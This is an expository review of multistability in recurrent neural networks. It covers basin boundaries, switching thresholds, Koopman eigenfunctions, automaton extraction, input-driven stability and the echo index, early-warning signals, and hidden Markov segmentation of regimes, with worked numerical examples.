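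A second design used a separate pair of neurons for each bit. All eight wanted switches then had a threshold of about 0.83, and the unwanted ones about 1.19. The unwanted switches flip both bits, which requires a displacement of 0.83 in each of two perpendicular planes, so geometry predicts a similar threshold of √(0.83² + 0.83²) ≈ 1.17.

The trained networks had 500 neurons with random internal connections. Training adjusted only the output weights, and the output fed back into the network. In one accurate network, the four attractors lay in a plane and the state spent most of its time near it, so the dynamics would appear two-dimensional in a standard analysis of the recording. But the pulses pushed the state out of this plane. Switches between attractors took place in three-dimensional spaces that were usually not aligned with the plane, so a plot of the plane alone would leave out these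 routes.

Another network made a visible mistake around step 13,200 that its mean squared error, only about 0.001, did not reveal. Its graph had six attractors instead of four. One of the extra attractors produced the output (−0.84, −0.40) rather than the required (−1, −1), and an arrow with a fairly high β led to it from the correct attractor. The mistake occurred when a pulse sent the network along this arrow. The strongest arrows from the extra attractors led back to correct ones, so the network behaved almost normally afterwards.

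A network's graph may also indicate how well it tolerates noise. Ceni and colleagues took two networks with nearly the same training error, about 0.0001, and added increasing noise over 100,000 steps. The network whose graph had two unwanted arrows and uneven values of β broke down at a noise level of 0.08, while the one with no unwanted arrows and balanced values broke down at 0.14. The difference is in the expected direction, but a comparison of two networks is weak evidence for a general rule.

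The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of directions. The grids for the 500-neuron networks had 12 points along each of three directions, or 1,728 runs per attractor. With ten directions, the same spacing would require about 62 billion runs per attractor. Even in three dimensions, the points were about 1.6 apart, coarse enough that the grid could miss a thin basin. Ceni and colleagues therefore interpret a missing arrow to mean that the connection between attractors is either absent or too small to detect.

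A graph of this kind can also be used to design a network. Ashwin and Postlethwaite (2020), in *Excitable Networks for Finite State Computation with Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, show how to construct a recurrent network for any directed graph. The network's state stays near one resting place for a long time and then moves quickly to the next. Depending on the parameters, either the resting places are stable and the state leaves only when a push exceeds a threshold, or they are not stable and the state moves on without any input or noise.

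### A function that is zero on the boundary

A grid gives distances to the boundary but not the boundary itself. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, look for a function ψ of the state that equals zero on the separatrix and nowhere else. They work in continuous time, where f(x) is the velocity of the state, and require that

∇ψ(x)·f(x) = λψ(x), with λ > 0.

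The left side of the equation is the rate at which ψ changes as the state moves, so ψ grows as e^(λt) along every trajectory unless it starts at zero. A smooth ψ must be zero on the separatrix, because states there flow into a saddle, where ψ has a finite value. If ψ started at any other value, it would grow without limit as the state approached the saddle. At the attractors, ψ goes to infinity. A function that satisfies this equation is a Koopman eigenfunction, and λ is its eigenvalue.

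One example has an exact solution. Let dx/dt = x − x³, which has attractors at −1 and +1 and an unstable point at 0. With λ = 1, the equation becomes ψ′(x)(x − x³) = ψ(x), so

ψ′/ψ = 1/(x − x³) = 1/x + 1/(2(1 − x)) − 1/(2(1 + x)).

Integrating both sides gives log|ψ| = log|x| − ½ log|1 − x²| plus a constant. Choosing the sign of ψ to match that of x gives

ψ(x) = x/√|1 − x²|.

ψ is zero only at x = 0, the boundary. The speed that a fixed-point search minimises is also zero at the two attractors, so it does not distinguish them from the boundary. ψ also gives travel times, because it grows by a factor of e in each unit of time. It is about 0.10 at x = 0.1 and 2.07 at x = 0.9, so the state takes ln(20.5), or 3.0 units of time, to move from the first point to the second. From x = 0.01, which is closer to the boundary, it takes 5.3 units to reach x = 0.9.

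For larger systems, Dabholkar and Barak train a second neural network to represent ψ. They adjust ψ to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation at many sampled states. The function ψ = 0 would satisfy the equation everywhere without providing any information. To rule it out, they divide this squared difference by the one that results when the two sides come from different, randomly paired states.

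The equation still has misleading solutions. In the example above, one can set ψ to zero for every negative x and leave it unchanged for positive x. Both sides are then zero throughout the negative half, so the equation holds, but the zeros of ψ now fill a whole basin. Dabholkar and Barak discourage such solutions with a penalty equal to the squared mean of ψ divided by its variance. The penalty favours functions that are positive in one basin and negative in the other.

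The other problem arises when there are several boundaries. If x and y both follow the equation above, independently of each other, the boundaries are the lines x = 0 and y = 0. But x/√|1 − x²| alone satisfies the equation for the combined system, and it misses the line y = 0. Dabholkar and Barak therefore train several versions of ψ on samples from around different points of the boundary. They find these points by taking a line between two attractors and repeatedly halving the stretch that contains the crossing, running the network each time to see which attractor it reaches. They then combine the versions into a geometric mean, which is zero wherever any of them is zero.

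Their largest neural-network test used a 64-unit recurrent network trained to hold one bit. Nobody can plot a boundary in 64 dimensions, so they drew random curves from one attractor to the other, each of which must cross the boundary. They then ran the network from 100 points on each curve to see which attractor it reached. The crossings found this way agreed closely with the points where ψ was zero. Training ψ took about five minutes.

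### The shortest push

Dabholkar and Barak use ψ to search for the smallest push that crosses the boundary, minimising |ψ| together with the distance from the current state. In the 64-unit network, the push they found was shorter than the crossings along the random curves and shorter than a push aimed straight at the other attractor. In a three-unit network holding two bits, a push aimed using ψ switched the memory, while one of the same size aimed at the target state failed.

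The shortest push that switches a system between attractors may not point toward the other attractor. For example, the system dx/dt = x − x³, dy/dt = 2x − y has attractors at (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Since x moves independently of y, the boundary between their basins is the line x = 0. From (1, 2), a push of just over 1 in the negative x direction is enough to cause a switch, and y then follows x to its new value. A push aimed at (−1, −2) crosses the boundary only after a distance of √5, or about 2.24, because most of it goes into changing y. A brief push along y alone never causes a switch, however large it is.

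The shortest push may therefore be one that no input can deliver. If the inputs to this system acted only briefly and only on y, they could not change its memory during the task, although a push of just over 1 along x still could. The thresholds of Ceni and colleagues are more relevant for predicting errors during the task, while the shortest push matters more to a researcher who can set the state directly.

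ψ can also represent boundaries that contain no fixed points. Dabholkar and Barak tested it on a system that circles at a steady rate and settles at a radius of either 1 or 3, with an unstable cycle at radius 2 as the boundary. The zeros of ψ recovered this boundary. The method comes with no guarantee, however, that a small error in the equation means a small error in the position of the boundary.

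Boundaries can be constructed more directly in networks of ReLU units, because these networks are linear within each region of the state space. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, start at a saddle, where the attracting eigenvectors give the local piece of the boundary exactly. They run sample points from this piece backwards in time into neighbouring regions, fit the next pieces and repeat. In a 15-dimensional network trained to choose between two options, the attractors were 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so the two choices were about equally resistant to disturbance. In a network fitted to recordings from a neuron, the resting state was 1.2 from the boundary, and the spiking cycle was 2.3 from it at the cycle's lowest point. It could therefore take a smaller push to start the spiking than to stop it at that point. The method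 works only if each network state has just one possible previous state, and it misses the boundary of any saddle that the initial search did not find.

Crabtree and colleagues map the boundaries without using the system's equations. They run the system from many starting states, train a classifier to predict which attractor each one reaches, and look for the boundary where the classifier is least certain. But the classifier is also uncertain where training examples are sparse, so a gap in the data can look like a boundary. They tested the method on a fractal, a chemical reactor and a model of atmospheric convection, but not on a recurrent network.

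### Basins with tentacles

These methods work best when the boundary is reasonably smooth. Kong and Lai (2026), in *Basin Geometry and Reliable Recall of Dynamical Memories in Reservoir Computing*, found networks with much more tangled boundaries. Like the 500-neuron networks above, these had random internal connections and a trained output that fed back into the network. Kong and Lai stored six or ten repeating patterns in each network, ran it from many points on two-dimensional slices of its state space, and recorded which pattern it settled into. Each basin had a solid "head" around its attractor and thin "tentacles" that wound between those of the other basins over much of the space.

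Kong and Lai measured f(ε), the fraction of starting states whose destination changes after a push of size ε. This fraction scales as f(ε) ∼ ε^α. For a smooth boundary, α = 1, so making the push 100,000 times smaller makes the fraction 100,000 times smaller. The network with ten patterns had α = 0.018, so the same reduction in push size lowers the fraction by only about 19%. With six patterns, α was 0.086. A recurrent network trained by backpropagation, the standard method, had a similar geometry, though this was a single example.

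The volume of a basin is then a poor guide to how secure its attractor is. In the six-pattern network, all 1,200 random starts reached one of the six patterns, and each pattern attracted roughly a sixth of them, yet the heads of the basins were small. This also casts doubt on β for such networks, because ν measures volume and the estimated threshold depends on whether a grid point lands in a tentacle. Kong and Lai instead use the radius of the head, which they define as the size of push from which the network still returns 90% of the time.

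Despite these tangled basins, a short piece of a stored pattern reliably brought back the rest. While the piece plays, it drives the network, and the distance between the network's state and the target trajectory shrinks roughly as d₀e^(−λt), where d₀ is the initial distance and λ now stands for the rate of shrinking. Recall succeeds once this distance is smaller than the head radius r, so the piece has to last about

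t = (1/λ) ln(d₀/r).

Given separately measured values of λ and r, the formula predicted the required length with an average error of 0.65 steps. A sustained input can therefore carry the state safely through a region where a single push would have an unpredictable result.

### What has to hold between inputs

All of these maps describe how a network behaves without input. Ceni and colleagues assume brief pulses with zero input in between, and leave longer-lasting inputs to future work. With a pulse on one step in ten, the average gap is short, and a state that has only just crossed a boundary moves slowly. The next pulse can therefore arrive while the state is still near the boundary, and the graph has no arrow for this case. Text is harder to handle because the network receives input at every step.

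Some tasks leave the network enough time to settle into an attractor. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, a pulse of 100 steps selects one of four rhythms, and the network sustains that rhythm through several thousand steps of zero input. The attractors in this task are probably cycles. The graph method could in principle include cycles, but Ceni and colleagues implemented it only for fixed points.

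Like a fixed-point search, making these maps requires a network, or a model fitted to recordings, that the researcher can start from any state. Dabholkar and Barak look for boundary points on lines between known attractors, so they could easily miss the boundary of an undiscovered basin.

### Extracting a finite automaton

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to recover the finite automaton that a trained recurrent network implements. This older approach needs no pauses. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. The 20 rules of the two-bit flip-flop task form such a table. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes the usual method, in which the researcher records the network's internal states on many strings of symbols,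 groups them into clusters, and draws an arrow for each symbol that leads from one cluster to another. If the same symbol leads from one cluster to two different ones, the researcher keeps the more frequent arrow.

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a 1996 proof by Casey that gives this approach some theoretical support. If a recurrent network robustly learns a language that a finite automaton can recognise, its state space must be organised to match that automaton. But the proof does not show which clusters to use.

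Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoid choosing the clusters in advance. A learning algorithm called L* proposes an automaton, and the researchers compare it with a rough one that initially groups all of the network's internal states together. When the two automata classify a string differently, the researchers check how the network classifies it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* revises it; otherwise the rough automaton was too coarse, and the researchers split one of its states. Each state in the final automaton therefore reflects a difference in how the network classifies some actual string.

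This method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. Clustering did much worse on networks that had learned to recognise balanced parentheses. Even with up to 100 clusters, it gave automata that only roughly matched the language, and only to a nesting depth of three. The method of Weiss and colleagues also revealed that one network, which recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples, wrongly accepted "25.net". For networks with such irregular behaviour, though, it produced large automata and ran out of time.

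The states of an automaton can form gradually during training. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a 100-unit network to report whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which requires an automaton with two states. At first, the extracted automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each training string. Then states began to merge, and once their number was finite, the network handled strings far longer than the ten symbols it had trained on. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) similarly found that continuing to train a network after it reached perfect accuracy compressed its state space and made the automaton easier to extract.

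An automaton's states may not be alternative stable states, because extracting an automaton doesn't involve testing whether its states coexist under the same input or whether the network returns to them after a small disturbance. For example, a machine that outputs the last symbol it received, +1 or −1, has two states, but the network x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + 0.8u(t) can do this with only one attractor under each input. In the odd-or-even machine, by contrast, a zero leaves both states unchanged, so they coexist under that input, while a constant stream of ones makes the machine alternate between them.

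A recent example shows that a network may not return to an automaton state after a push, even when several such states coexist. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to do arithmetic by reading, writing and moving on a grid of symbols. To extract an automaton, they grouped internal states that lay within a distance ε of one another, and halved ε whenever the groups gave contradictory transitions. They proved that the extracted automata add and multiply numbers of any length correctly. The proof extends to the networks themselves only under the assumption that no further run would change the extracted graph.

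In the main design, each symbol multiplies the internal state by a fixed matrix, so the difference between two runs that receive the same symbols is multiplied by the same matrices. If two automaton states stay apart, a run displaced from one toward the other by one hundredth of the distance between them stays displaced by one hundredth of their separation. The network never corrects this displacement, so the states are not attractors. Some of these networks still added two 5,000-digit numbers without a mistake, which took 50,070,010 steps.

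## What stability means when the input keeps changing

The fixed points and boundaries described so far are those of a network with constant input. If the input changes at every step, as it does with text, the update map changes too, and the state may never reach a fixed point of any one map. In the sentiment networks, for example, new words arrived before the effect of "not" had faded. Mathematicians call such a system input-driven, or nonautonomous.

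### Pulses, held inputs and hysteresis

With an input, the one-unit network becomes

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t)).

Suppose the state is at −0.96 and the input is zero except for a pulse that lasts one step. A pulse of 1.5 moves the state to −0.39, which is still negative, so the state falls back to −0.96. A pulse of 2.0 moves it to 0.08, just across the boundary at zero, and it then climbs to 0.96. A one-step pulse must exceed 1.915 to cause the switch, because 2x + u must become positive.

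A much weaker input is enough to switch the state if it lasts. As a held input u rises, the negative fixed point moves up until it meets the unstable one at x = −0.707, where the slope of the map is 1. They meet at u ≈ 0.533, and above that value the negative state no longer exists. With u held at 0.5, the state settles at −0.80. With u held at 0.6, it becomes positive after 12 steps. If the input returns to zero after 11 steps, the state has only reached −0.15 and falls back to −0.96. An input can therefore briefly exceed the bifurcation value without any lasting effect.

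Raising and lowering u slowly produces hysteresis. As u rises from 0, the state moves from −0.96 to −0.87 at u = 0.4 and −0.80 at u = 0.5, then jumps to about 0.99 when u passes 0.533. As u falls again, the state stays on the upper branch, at 0.98 when u = 0.4, 0.96 when u = 0 and 0.80 when u = −0.5. It jumps to about −0.99 only when u drops below −0.533.

A sweep like this can test for coexistence if it is slow. The system x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + 0.8u(t), which has one attractor for each input, also traces a loop under a fast sweep because its state lags behind the input. That loop shrinks away as the sweep slows, while the tanh network's loop remains.

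Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, ran sweeps of this kind on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open language model. Jones kept the prompt fixed and repeatedly fed a single vector back into the same position, instead of letting the text grow token by token. This vector was the average of all token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), weighted by the model's probabilities for the next token. Each step therefore applies the same map, which takes 896 numbers to 896 new ones. Its two settings are the sampling temperature and the strength of a steering vector added inside the model.

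When every run begins from the same starting state, each pair of settings appears to have one outcome. Jones also tried three other starting states and four sweeps in which each run began from the final state of a neighbouring run. With these runs included, two families of repeating text both appeared at 9,675 of the 49,152 pairs. Jones then examined eight places where the outcome from the original starting state changed from one family to the other. In two of them, both families existed on both sides of the change, so only the basin had changed. In two others, one family ended, and the remaining four were unresolved. A computer-assisted proof established that two different attracting cycles coexist at one pair of settings, so the model's map is multistable in the strict sense, though only in this artificial loop.

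In ordinary generation, a behaviour can also persist after an input ends because the model continues from the text it has already written. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) drove a single neuron to steer language models, then released it. One of the induced behaviours mostly disappeared, but a switch into another language persisted, with a score of 0.83 to 1.0. The researchers then gave the model an opening written in that language, without driving the neuron. It continued in the language on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 from an ordinary opening. The existing text was enough to explain the persistence without a second stable state inside the model.

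### When freezing the input is safe

A researcher can analyse an input-driven network by freezing the input at its current value and finding the attractors of the resulting map. These attractors are a good guide if the input changes slowly compared with the time the network takes to settle. If the frozen fixed point moves a distance v at each step and the map's slope there is λ, between 0 and 1, the state trails the fixed point by about v/(1 − λ). In the tanh network, this lag is 1.2v at u = 0 but about 11v at u = 0.53. The same rate of input change can therefore be slow relative to settling in one part of the range and fast in another.

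With a fast input, frozen maps can give the wrong number of stable states. When u alternates between +0.6 and −0.6 at every step, the network has two stable responses. A state that starts out positive settles into alternating between 0.98 and 0.88, and one that starts out negative settles into alternating between −0.88 and −0.98. Neither reaches the frozen fixed point on the opposite side. Each input value held constant leaves just one attractor, near +0.99 or −0.99, so from the frozen maps one would expect a single response that swings between the two. Both responses persist as long as each input value lasts no more than 13 steps, but at 14 steps they merge into one.

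Ashwin and Ceni (2023), in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, prove that when a network switches between a finite set of inputs and every input lasts long enough, each consistent sequence of frozen attractors corresponds to a stable response. If one of the inputs also has a single attractor that draws in every state, there is only one stable response. The required duration depends on the network. Their two-unit example has two attractors under one input and one under the other, and the second input must last about 30 steps to carry every state out of the upper basin.

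They then drove this network with random sequences from 50 starting states and counted the groups of final states. Two responses remained when the runs of the second input were short enough, and only one when the runs could exceed 30 steps. The count also depended on how long they observed the network. After 100 steps the states had not gathered into groups, and after 1,000 steps some sequences with one response still appeared to have two. A clear boundary emerged at 2,000 steps.

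### Counting responses instead of fixed points

To define stability for a changing input, we have to compare whole trajectories. An entire solution is a sequence of states that obeys the update rule under a given input sequence and extends indefinitely into the past and the future. A network has the echo state property for an input sequence if it has exactly one entire solution under that input. The usual interpretation is that the starting state stops affecting the network's activity, which becomes an "echo" of the input alone.

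This interpretation can fail. To find where a network should be now, one can start it from all possible states at some time in the past, then move the starting time further and further back. The set of present states that remains is the pullback attractor. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, show its limits with the system

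x(t+1) = tanh(u(t)·x(t)/(1 + |x(t)|)),

where u is 1/1.5 before time zero and 1.5 afterwards. Before time zero every state shrinks towards 0, so the only entire solution is x = 0, and this is also the pullback attractor. After time zero the slope at 0 is 1.5, and any state that isn't exactly 0 moves away to about +0.41 or −0.41. The system has the echo state property on paper, but in use it has two outcomes.

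Ceni and colleagues therefore count only entire solutions that attract nearby states at a uniform rate, in the future as well as the past. The echo index is the number of these solutions, provided that together they attract almost every starting state and stay a minimum distance apart. An index of 1 means almost every starting state leads to the same response. The index is undefined if the network's behaviour doesn't divide up this way, for example because it is chaotic.

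Weak inputs can preserve multistability. Ceni and colleagues prove that if a fixed point under constant input draws nearby states closer at each step, small variations in the input turn it into a stable moving response. In the tanh network, this holds for any sequence of inputs between −0.53 and 0.53. A state x below −0.707 stays below that value because 2x + u is at most −0.88. Nearby states there also converge. The same is true of states above 0.707.

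Strong inputs force a single response because they push every unit into the flat part of its activation function, where differences between states shrink. The proof requires every unit to receive some input and excludes inputs that nearly cancel at a unit. For the tanh network, inputs beyond about ±2.89 at every step are enough to guarantee a single response. Between these two ranges, the number of responses depends on the order and timing of the inputs, as in the alternation between +0.6 and −0.6.

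The number of stable responses can change with the input while the network's weights stay fixed. Ceni and colleagues show this with the map tanh(1.01x + wu), where u is random between −1 and 1 and w sets its strength. Without input, the map has attractors at about ±0.17. At w = 0.0006, below the critical value of about 0.0007, ten starting states ended up on two separate responses. At w = 0.05, they all converged on one response that fluctuated around zero. At w = 0.01, there was also one response, but it kept switching between the neighbourhoods of the two original attractors. A recording of this last case would show two clusters, with long stays in each and abrupt moves between them, so it would be easy to mistake for a network moving between alternative stable states. Replaying the same input from other starting states shows that there is only one response, because all the runs converge.

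The replay test also works on large networks. Ceni and colleagues trained a network of 500 units on a context-dependent task. The network received two irregular signals and had to copy one of them to its output. Pulses, about one every 100 steps, determined which one. A second output had to hold the current context as +1 or −1. After training, they switched off the pulses, kept the signals running and started the network from 100 random states. Every run joined one of two moving paths, one for each context. The paths looked complex and unstable when plotted, but they hardly depended on where in its basin a run began. This is good evidence that the network stores the context as a choice between two coexisting responses, although 100 starts could miss a small third basin.

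The boundary between basins also moves with the input. In a two-unit example with an echo index of 2, Ceni and colleagues started two runs 10⁻¹¹ apart, close to the boundary. The runs stayed together for about 230 steps and then went to different responses. A boundary mapped under one frozen input can therefore place a state in the wrong basin. A rare, strong input can also merge two responses permanently, so an echo index measured on ordinary inputs holds only for inputs that stay in the same range.

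A researcher has to multiply the Jacobians along a moving response to check whether it is stable, because a disturbance can grow at one step and shrink at the next. In the tanh network whose input alternates between ±0.6, the slopes along the positive response are about 0.07 and 0.46, so a small disturbance shrinks to about 3% of its size every two steps. In larger systems, single steps can be misleading. In Jones's language-model loop, the largest possible growth in one step was positive on average for every combination of settings tested, whether the loop ended in a cycle or in chaos. Growth measured over 16-step blocks had the same sign as the long-run rate in 22 of 24 sampled combinations, compared with 13 for single steps.

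### Slower recovery as a warning

A network that is about to lose an attractor recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. In the tanh network, the slope at the negative fixed point rises towards 1 as a held input approaches 0.533:

| Held input | Negative fixed point | Slope | Steps for a small disturbance to shrink to a tenth | Variance of the state (added noise = 1) |
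|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | 0.166 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| 0.4 | −0.87 | 0.475 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | 0.714 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.53 | −0.74 | 0.912 | 25 | 5.9 |
| 0.533 | −0.71 | 1 | no fixed rate | no limit |

The last column gives a linear estimate for weak random noise added to the state at each step. Because each disturbance lasts longer, they accumulate and the variance rises. The correlation between successive deviations (the lag-one autocorrelation) equals the slope, so it also rises towards 1. An observer who can't see the equations can look for these two trends in a recording.

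The trends apply only to some kinds of switch. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Beyond Critical Slowing Down*, sort abrupt transitions by their cause. An attractor may vanish as conditions slowly change, noise or a single large shock may carry the state out of an intact basin, or conditions may change too fast for the state to keep up. In the tanh network, a slow rise past 0.533 is the first kind and a pulse of 2.0 is a shock. The slope before the pulse is 0.17 whether or not a pulse is coming, so monitoring could not predict the pulse.

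The same is true of escape through noise. Suppose the input is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. A value above 1.915 occurs about once in 16,000 steps, and several smaller values in a row can also cause a switch. The attractor does not become less stable before the switch.

Both mechanisms can operate near a bifurcation. At u = 0.53, the negative attractor is only about 0.06 from the boundary, compared with 0.96 at u = 0, so even modest noise will probably cause a switch before the attractor disappears. In a one-variable model, Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, find that the recovery rate falls with the square root of the distance to the bifurcation, while the barrier against escape falls with the distance to the power 3/2. Reducing the distance to a quarter halves the recovery rate but cuts the barrier to an eighth.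 A measured recovery rate therefore doesn't give the risk of escape directly.

### Missed and false warnings

Even when an attractor is disappearing, the signs may appear too late. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, consider a system that is losing stability along one direction while an observer measures a mixture of that direction and another, stable one. The measured variance is

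σ_X²/(4√|λ|) + σ_Y²/(2β).

Here λ is the control setting, which rises towards its critical value of 0; σ_X and σ_Y are the strengths of the noise that the critical and stable directions contribute to the measurement; and β is the recovery rate in the stable direction. Only the first term grows as λ approaches 0.

Suppose λ starts at −0.5, with σ_X = 1 and β = 1, and an alarm sounds when the variance has risen by 50%. Without noise from the stable direction, the alarm sounds at λ = −0.22, a little over halfway to the bifurcation. With σ_Y = 10 in that direction, it sounds at about λ = −0.0001, almost at the bifurcation. A network's state has hundreds or thousands of directions, so an arbitrary direction is likely to have only a small component along the critical one.

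Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also require the noise to vary much faster than the system recovers, and the system to recover much faster than conditions change. Text does not separate these time scales by itself, because each new word disturbs the state and the same words carry any lasting change of subject or instruction.

False alarms are also possible. Let two variables follow a(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + kb(t) and b(t+1) = 0.5b(t), with independent noise of equal strength added to both. Both eigenvalues are 0.5 for every k. As k rises from zero, the variance of a grows without limit and its lag-one autocorrelation climbs from 0.5 towards 0.8. Both warning signs therefore appear even though the system is no closer to losing its attractor. Such systems are non-normal, meaning that their eigenvectors are not at right angles, and disturbances can grow for a while before they die out. In a non-normal example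 taken from earlier work, Chekroun and Lucarini raised the variance a thousandfold and the autocorrelation to 0.9997 without changing the system's underlying decay rates.

This problem can affect neural networks. According to *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026), networks that apply the same layers repeatedly are substantially non-normal even with random weights. Chekroun and Lucarini's remedy is to measure along the slow mode itself. In their example, the slow mode's autocorrelation stays constant when the false signs rise.

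A real trend may still be of little use for prediction. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, examined temperature records from honeybee colonies. Their models predicted slowing before a collapse, and the records contained such trends, but these barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature distinguished them slightly better. A study of warning signs in a neural network would also need to compare runs that switch states with runs that don't.

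### Applications to neural networks

Researchers have applied parts of this theory to neural networks, in several cases to training. In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025), the length of a model's solutions varied most at the point in training when its accuracy jumped, so the peak in variability gave no advance warning. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes grokking, a sudden late improvement on unseen examples, to noise in training that carries the weights out of a metastable state.

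*Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* provides the clearest measurement of critical slowing down in networks with fixed weights. In trained networks near a bifurcation of the kind in the tanh example, the recovery rate was proportional to the distance to the bifurcation raised to a measured power of 0.5004 ± 0.0019, where theory predicts ½. The researchers calculated the theory's coefficients from the trained map, so this confirms the mechanism but doesn't test whether someone watching an ordinary run could have predicted a switch.

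Just past the bifurcation, an attractor has vanished but trajectories still linger near its ghost, as in the tanh network with u held at 0.55. Jones used the language model's derivatives to predict how long the switch would take in 48 such cases, before running the test trajectories. Forty-two predictions were correct to within one iteration of the loop's return map, and the other six were 3 to 5% too short. These forecasts require the model's equations.

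None of these studies tests whether rising variance or autocorrelation can predict a switch in a running network. These signals may not predict one common switch in language models, the exit from a repetition loop. Farid found that exits from such loops in the open models GPT-2 and Pythia follow the law for noise-driven escape over a barrier. The barrier is the gap between the model's score for the repeated token and its score for the best alternative. This gap widens as the loop continues and then levels off, so the loop gets no easier to leave before an unlikely token ends it.

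## Splitting a trajectory into regimes

A researcher with only a recording of a network can still divide its trajectory into regimes, each a stretch that one simple statistical rule describes well. Neuroscientists have done this with recordings of single neurons since 1995, according to *The Metastable Mind* (Gozukara, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). The reported regimes last from a fraction of a second to days.

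### Hidden labels

The standard tool is the hidden Markov model. It assumes that the system has an unobserved label at each step, and that this label determines the probability of each observation, called the emission probability. A transition matrix gives the probability of moving from each label to each other label in one step. Most authors call the labels "hidden states", but a label is much less detailed than the full state of a network.

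*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains the model with a diary of how many ice creams someone ate each day. The labels are hot and cold weather. The first day is hot with probability 0.8, and each later day is hot with probability 0.6 after a hot day and 0.5 after a cold one. On a hot day the chances of one, two or three ice creams are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and on a cold day they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. In a recording of a network, the activity at each step replaces the number of ice creams, and each label typically stands for a cluster of states around an average.

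Suppose the diary reads three, one, three. A forward pass computes, for each day and label, the joint probability of that label and the entries so far. On day one this is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for hot and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for cold. On day two it is

hot: (0.32 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.0404
cold: (0.32 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.069.

From the first two entries alone, the probability that day two was cold is therefore 63%. A backward pass then computes the probability of the later entries given each label, which is 0.28 if day two was hot and 0.25 if it was cold. Multiplying the two passes and rescaling lowers the probability of cold to 60%, because three ice creams on day three are slightly more likely after a hot day. Replacing the sums in the forward pass with maxima gives the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most probable sequence of labels, in this case hot, cold, hot.

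Usually the researcher doesn't know the probabilities either. The Baum–Welch algorithm, described in lecture notes from the University of Auckland, starts with a guess and runs both passes. It then estimates how many times each transition and emission occurred, turns these expected counts into new probabilities, and repeats until the fit stops improving. In the diary, the expected number of hot-to-hot transitions is 0.72 and of hot-to-cold transitions 0.62, so the first update lowers the probability of staying hot from 0.6 to 0.54. The fit never gets worse between rounds, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so researchers repeat the procedure from several initial guesses.

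### How long a regime lasts

If a label has probability p of staying the same at each step, a visit to it lasts exactly d steps with probability p^(d−1)(1 − p). The average visit lasts 1/(1 − p) steps, which is 5 steps when p = 0.8.

This is a geometric distribution, and *Flexible estimation of the state dwell-time distribution in hidden semi-Markov models* (2021) notes that its most likely value is always one step. With p = 0.8, 20% of visits last one step and 11% last more than ten.

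A hidden Markov model may predict the wrong distribution of visit lengths, because its probability of switching depends only on the current label and not on how long the system has held it. In the earlier example, where the input alternates every fifty steps, every visit lasts about fifty steps. A hidden Markov model can match that average if the probability of keeping the same label at each step is p = 0.98, but it then predicts that 13% of visits will last more than a hundred steps, when none do.

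Hidden semi-Markov models remove this restriction by giving each label its own distribution of dwell times. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) treats the ordinary hidden Markov model as the special case in which all these distributions are geometric. Because the end of the data cuts short the last visit in a recording, the paper uses the probability that this visit lasts at least as long as the part observed.

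Dwell times are weak evidence of what causes the switches between regimes. If noise pushes the state out of a deep basin, the chance of leaving is nearly constant at each step, so dwell times roughly follow a geometric distribution. If the state is instead moving slowly past the ghost of a vanished attractor, each passage takes a similar time.

### How many regimes?

Adding labels never worsens the best possible fit, so researchers penalise complexity. The two usual criteria start from −2 log L, where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The Akaike criterion (AIC) adds 2 for every parameter, and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) adds log n for every parameter, where n is the number of observations. Researchers choose the model with the lowest total.

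These criteria often choose too many labels when the model is slightly wrong. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) reports simulations with two true labels and seven kinds of small departure from the model. AIC and BIC mostly overestimated the number of labels in all seven. When the dwell times were not geometric, BIC chose three labels in all 100 runs. An extra label can make up for a feature the model lacks. For example, two labels in succession can imitate one label with more regular dwell times. A third criterion, ICL, which favours labels that overlap little, did very well in the same tests.

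AIC and BIC can also choose too few labels, as both tended to do in *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015) on simulated data with eight true labels. AIC found the correct number nearly half the time, and BIC did worse. Neither criterion has a theoretical justification for choosing the number of labels in a hidden Markov model, according to *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024).

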